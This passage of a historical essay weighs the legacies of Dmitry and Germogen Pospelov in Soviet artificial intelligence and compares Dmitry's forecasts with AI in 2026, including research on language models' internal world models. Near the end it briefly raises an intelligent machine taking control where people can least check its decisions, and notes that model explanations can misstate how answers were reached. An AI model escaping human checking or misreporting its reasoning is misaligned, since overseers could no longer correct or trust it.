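Kolesnikov and Tarasov both call Dmitry the father of AI in the USSR and Russia and then, in almost the same words, the creator and first president of the association, so their judgements are hardly independent. Most of the other praise also comes from people close to him. Andrew says the short speeches at the 2003 symposium were mostly by students and former colleagues. They knew the work well, but were unlikely to ask at Dmitry's seventieth birthday whether somebody else deserved the credit.

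The Russian Virtual Computer Museum gives Germogen just as much credit. It calls him the founder of the Soviet scientific school of AI, says that he established the association, and lists Dmitry among the "colleagues and pupils" who continued research that Germogen had started.

The dates don't support this version. Dmitry's psychonics seminar met 92 times between 1964 and 1970, while Germogen's team worked out the principles of its own AI systems in the early 1970s. The museum's list also includes Yuri Klykov and Vadim Vagin, Dmitry's first graduate students, who had defended their dissertations at the Power Engineering Institute by 1968, the year he moved to the Computing Centre. Dmitry himself named Aksel Berg and another cyberneticist, Mikhail Gavrilov, as his teachers in science.

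Besides his administrative work, Germogen led a group that built planning systems for the economy and a design program called MAVR, which assembled a mathematical model from an engineer's description of a device and then generated a program to do the calculations. In the museum's example, MAVR produced a draft design for a refrigeration plant in 8 hours of computer time. A team of twelve would have needed a combined 1,600 to 3,800 working hours, or roughly three to eight weeks. The comparison leaves out the time it took to build MAVR's knowledge base, which would matter less with each new design.

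Kirtchik's division of the credit between the two men carries more weight, because she worked from the Academy's archives and was not writing about her own teacher. Tarasov's detailed account comes close to hers, despite the title he gives Dmitry. He describes a "duet of Pospelovs" and says it was Germogen who spent almost two decades winning recognition for the field. Dmitry's claim looks stronger for only one institution, the association, because he was its president, but the rival accounts of who set it up both come from admirers.

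### Who was left out

Both claims also depend on what the Academy agreed to call AI. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, at Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences, were working out when a rule that fits past cases can be trusted on new ones. Suppose a program diagnoses fever with rules of the form "ill if the temperature is above t". With one patient, t can be set to fit either diagnosis. With two patients at different temperatures, no value of t can make the cooler one ill and the hotter one healthy. Because these rules can't fit every set of diagnoses, finding one that fits a hundred patients is good evidence for it. It would be no evidence if the rules were flexible enough to fit any set of diagnoses for those patients. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured this flexibility by the largest number of cases that a family of rules can fit whatever the answers are, which is one for the fever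 rules.

This is now a basic part of machine learning theory. But neither man belonged to the Academy's AI bodies or took part in the international AI meetings held in the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and the same was true of a competing machine learning group under Mark Aizerman at the same institute. Their kind of research came under "adaptive systems" and "bionics", which had a separate section in the cybernetics council. The chess program Kaissa, which Dmitry and his colleagues classed as operations research, also came from the Institute of Control Sciences.

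Kirtchik explains the boundary as a way to distinguish the programme from statistical methods. Like Kaissa's search, finding patterns in data statistically did not imitate human thinking, so it didn't qualify. All three excluded groups worked at one institute, so rivalry between institutes may also have played a part. Kirtchik doesn't say whether anyone turned Vapnik or Aizerman away, and they may never have wanted to join.

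It is reasonable to call Dmitry the founder of the school of thought that the Academy recognised as AI, and Germogen the founder of most of its institutions. "Founder of Soviet AI" is too broad a title for either man, because AI now includes statistical learning and chess programs, which other people in Moscow developed without them.

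## What did he think machines could and could not do?

In 1961 the science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov published a story about 1,400 young mathematicians who gather in a stadium and pass ones and zeros to each other by fixed rules. After a few hours they learn that together they have translated a phrase from Portuguese into Russian, without any of them knowing what they were doing. The organiser says this proves that machines cannot think, because nobody claims that a computer's parts can. Kirtchik points out that the argument closely resembles the "Chinese room", which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

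A public lecture that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave the same year contains a possible reply. He said that a system with very many parts can acquire new properties even if each part does only arithmetic. If so, it might not matter that nobody in the stadium knew what the phrase meant. Kolmogorov was "a big sceptic" about thinking machines in practice, but he thought that scientists could in principle model the mind. The usual Soviet position, by contrast, was that computers could help people think but couldn't have new ideas, and that they lacked the social life from which human thought comes.

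In his 1969 essay "'Consciousness', 'Self-Awareness' and Computing Machines", Dmitry Pospelov called for a sign-based model of the world inside the machine. He presented the model as "the only way to extend a machine's ability to solve creative problems" and to adapt the machine to an unexplored environment. So he treated creativity as something a machine could have more or less of, while many of his colleagues treated it as what set people apart.

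He was more cautious in an interview published in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a widely read newspaper, on 28 April 1976. In Kirtchik's paraphrase, he said that no AI program could yet imitate natural human intelligence, which was irreducible to logic or calculation. A better program could make the first claim out of date, though it was true in 1976. The second is about people, so it would still apply however good programs became.

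Germogen Pospelov went further, writing in 1985 that a machine "has no intellect of its own" and that a chess tournament between computers is really a tournament between their programmers. In 1986, while asking the Academy to support the field, he told its members that AI "in the literal sense of the word does not exist and will not exist". The Russian Virtual Computer Museum reports that he regarded the term as a metaphor.

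No experiment could refute Germogen, because he would credit any success to the programmers. Gerovitch argues that research might one day show that a machine can think, but can never conclusively show that no machine can. Germogen's "will not exist" therefore has to rest on a definition of intelligence that excludes machines from the start. His chess example is also weaker now, since programs learn the game by playing against themselves and beat everyone who worked on them. These programs still depend on the programmers' skill at building learning programs, but no longer on their skill at chess.

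### Modelling the whole psyche

Dmitry defined the field most broadly in *Fantasy or Science: On the Way to Artificial Intelligence* (1982). In Tarasov's translation, he says AI research should aim at "studying and modeling of Human Psyche" so that technical systems can simulate it and solve practical problems that people conventionally regard as intelligent. Tarasov explains that "psyche" includes both the conscious and unconscious mind, and that psychologists divide the conscious part into knowing, feeling and willing.

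This covers much more than reasoning. Gerovitch records a joke from AI researchers' folklore in which a machine can think but doesn't, because it doesn't want to, and it doesn't want to because it can't want. The joke points to the practical problem of setting priorities. A dispatcher worried about a storm checks the moorings before the paperwork, but a machine with forty tasks and nothing that works as worry does needs some other way to decide what comes first.

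Gerovitch cites the book and Tsetlin's own work for an attempt to put one small piece of psychology into a machine. Tsetlin's automata could try to predict what the others would do before choosing for themselves. Suppose ten automata share two feeders. Feeder A gives 60 units of food a day and feeder B gives 40, and the automata at each feeder divide its food equally. Today eight are at A and get 7.5 units each, while the two at B get 20 each. Automata that react only to these figures will all choose B tomorrow. If one automaton predicts that the others will do this, it will stay at A and get all 60 units, while the other nine get about 4.4 each.

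A machine gains from modelling how others reason only if its model is roughly right. If an automaton assumes that all the others will foresee the rush and choose A, it will choose B to avoid them, and end up sharing 40 units with nine automata that didn't foresee the rush. Tsetlin's model gave the same pattern. One step of guessing raised both the individual's and the group's winnings, but a second step lowered them when the other automata weren't guessing at all.

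The cultural theorist Yuri Lotman identified a problem with using the human mind as a model. Gerovitch quotes him as saying that, because people are the only example available, it is almost impossible to tell which of their features belong to reason in general and which are accidents of its human form. For example, people forget most of what they hear within minutes. An engineer modelling the psyche has to decide whether to leave this out as a defect or include it as part of how people pick out what matters, and Dmitry's definition doesn't help with that choice.

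Tarasov sees the 1982 definition, and psychonics generally, as a precursor of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks that people can. That sort of ambition was not new, since Newell, Simon and Shaw had called their program a *General* Problem Solver in 1959. Dmitry was distinctive in proposing to pursue it through human psychology in all its parts. He was a forerunner in a strong sense only if later AI confirms that approach.

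### Why a machine might need fairy tales

In *From Amoeba to Robot* (1987), Dmitry and Modest Gaaze-Rapoport drew on Propp and on the literary scholar Mikhail Bakhtin's interpretation of the masks of Italian comedy. Propp had shown that Russian wonder tales reuse a few roles, such as the villain, the hero and the donor who gives the hero something magical, and that their events come in much the same order. The Italian masks work similarly, since an audience that recognises Harlequin already has a good idea of how he will behave.

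Suppose a young man in a tale shares his bread with an old woman by the road. A program limited to physical facts will record only that he gave her some bread, while one that uses Propp's scheme can identify her as a possible donor and the bread as a test, and predict that she will help him later. AI researchers call a stereotyped structure of this kind a frame. Tarasov credits Dmitry with frames for acts and with computer analysis of how fairy-tale heroes behave.

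The same problem comes up at work. If a docker gives the foreman a bottle of brandy, it may be a birthday present, a bribe or thanks for a favour, and you can't tell which from the bottle alone. A machine meant to manage a port full of people needs to know what such gestures usually mean.

Kirtchik concludes that, for Dmitry, no machine could become intelligent without taking in human culture and what things mean to people. This is her summary, not a quotation, but it fits his method and the ideas of Lotman, who argued in 1977 that a theory of AI should start from culture and not from the individual mind. The Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov likewise thought that intelligence came from the shared activity of generations, but he used this to argue against thinking machines. Dmitry in effect turned this objection into a requirement that engineers build human culture into their machines.

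His scheme for doing so fell far short of the requirement. Propp's roles fit only one kind of story, in which events follow a known order. Offices and families would need their own schemes, and somebody would have to write each one.

*Dmitry Alexandrovich Pospelov diversity of worlds* (Kobrinskii, 2020) describes what Pospelov wrote outside his AI work, including stories and poems in which the virtual merges with the real, and a book on the mystical painter Peter Fateev. According to Math-Net.Ru, the journal issue containing Kobrinskii's article opens with Pospelov's essay "Where Virtual Worlds Disappear?"

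### Rules for machines, and the question of danger

In 1990 Dmitry and V. A. Shuster published *Normative Behaviour in the World of People and Machines*. Normative behaviour is behaviour that can be judged against a norm, such as a traffic rule or a custom. In *The Normativity of the Behaviour of Autonomous Robots* (2020), the legal scholar Anatolii Shulga cites the book as an example of scientists applying the term to machines as well as people.

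Shulga is concerned with who should answer for the harm when a robot breaks a rule. An operator who is steering the robot is responsible, but the answer is unclear when the robot acts alone, because in Shulga's view the law governs only conscious, willed behaviour, and robots have neither consciousness nor will. A machine can therefore follow or break a rule without being responsible for the result, which would matter if a machine were in charge of a port.

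Kirtchik's history reports no warning from Dmitry that intelligent machines might be dangerous, and the statements of 1969, 1976 and 1982 quoted above contain none. This doesn't mean he thought they were safe, since he wrote at least a dozen books and Kirtchik was mainly interested in how Soviet scientists thought about control.

Other people in the Soviet Union did raise the subject. In a 1964 story, Ilyenkov named the supreme machine "Control System", and Kirtchik reads it as an attack on subordinating human life to optimisation. In a discussion published in 1970, A. V. Shileiko said the main question was what computers should and shouldn't do, not what they could do. Gerovitch also discusses the American computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who objected to AI on moral grounds because he thought computers could do so much.

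Kirtchik, in *Les vues soviétiques de l'intelligence artificielle*, places Dmitry Pospelov's idea of AI on the blurred boundary between controlling machines and managing human societies. An "intelligent" machine would eventually take control where things had become too complex for people to manage. If so, it would take over when people were least able to check its decisions. Denying that the machine thinks does not reduce that risk, because a bad instruction to a tug does the same damage either way.

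### His forecasts and AI in 2026

Tarasov presents Dmitry as a forerunner of several later fields, and other admirers say that modern AI has confirmed much of what he outlined. Most of his statements were about what machines would need and gave no dates, so it is hard to judge how accurate they were.

*Ten hot topics in AI studies*, his 1996 survey, lists research priorities that include argument as an alternative to strict deduction, programs that explain their conclusions, the understanding and writing of texts, pictures that help people think, and systems of several agents. Understanding and writing texts did become central to AI. Explanation is still a problem, because a language model's explanation of its reasoning doesn't always match how it reached the answer. But researchers were already working on all these subjects in 1996, so the list is better evidence of good judgement than of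 foresight.

His ideas about culture have held up best. Dmitry was right that machines would need to absorb culture, but they absorbed it from texts, without the analysis he thought engineers would have to supply. Developers train language models to predict the next word or part of a word in enormous quantities of human writing, including fairy tales. A current model can explain why the young man should share his bread and suggest several reasons for the docker's brandy, though nobody had to give it Propp's roles.

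His view that human intelligence is irreducible to logic or calculation has held up less well, at least as a guide to what computers can imitate. A language model runs on calculation, mostly multiplying and adding, and by late 2026 such models were writing large programs and proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Kolmogorov's remark about parts that do only arithmetic was the better guide. One can still argue that people think in some other way, or that the machines only imitate thought, but in 1976 Dmitry was talking about imitation, and calculation has taken that much further than he seems to have expected. He was closer to right about logic, since programs that reasoned from hand-written rules never came close to doing such a wide range of things.

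Tarasov also counts decentralised control among Dmitry's contributions to the study of systems with many agents. Developers now put teams of AI agents to work on a single project, but often a lead agent or a person divides up the work and checks the results. These teams confirm that dividing a task among agents is useful. Dmitry's book with Varshavsky made the stronger claim that agents can work together without central control.

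Pospelov's 1969 claim that an internal model of the world was the only way forward is the hardest to judge. Nobody writes a description of the world into a language model, as the dispatchers were supposed to do for situational control. If he meant that designers had to build the world model themselves, he was wrong. But a system might form one during training without anyone intending it to.

There is some evidence that this happens. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it no rules and no board, yet could work out from its internal numbers which squares were black, white or empty. When they changed those numbers as if a disc had been flipped, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using something like a board to choose its moves.

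Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a much worse internal model in 2024. They trained a language model on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and it gave valid routes almost every time. But when they reconstructed a street map from its answers, the map contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut its success rate to about two-thirds. In 2025 Vafa's group trained another model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation.

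Also in 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that bears directly on Dmitry's claim. Roughly, any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and one can recover that model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot will try a sticky switch 100 times and must first bet on whether the switch will work more than a given number of times. If it bets "more" for every number up to 70 and "not more" after that, it acts as if the switch works about 70% of the time. Enough bets like this reveal what the robot expects each action to do.

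The theorem assumes a simplified environment that the agent can observe completely, so it doesn't prove that today's language models have good models of the world. It is compatible with the taxi result, because a system can produce ordinary routes with a bad map but has trouble when it must adapt. Dmitry's claim was about adapting a machine to an unexplored environment, where the case for an internal model is strong.

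He also expected the model to consist of signs whose meanings people could state. The Othello program represented the board as a pattern of numbers, and the researchers had to train a second program to read it. By contrast, a dispatcher who knew Dmitry's notation could have looked up which ship was at which berth.
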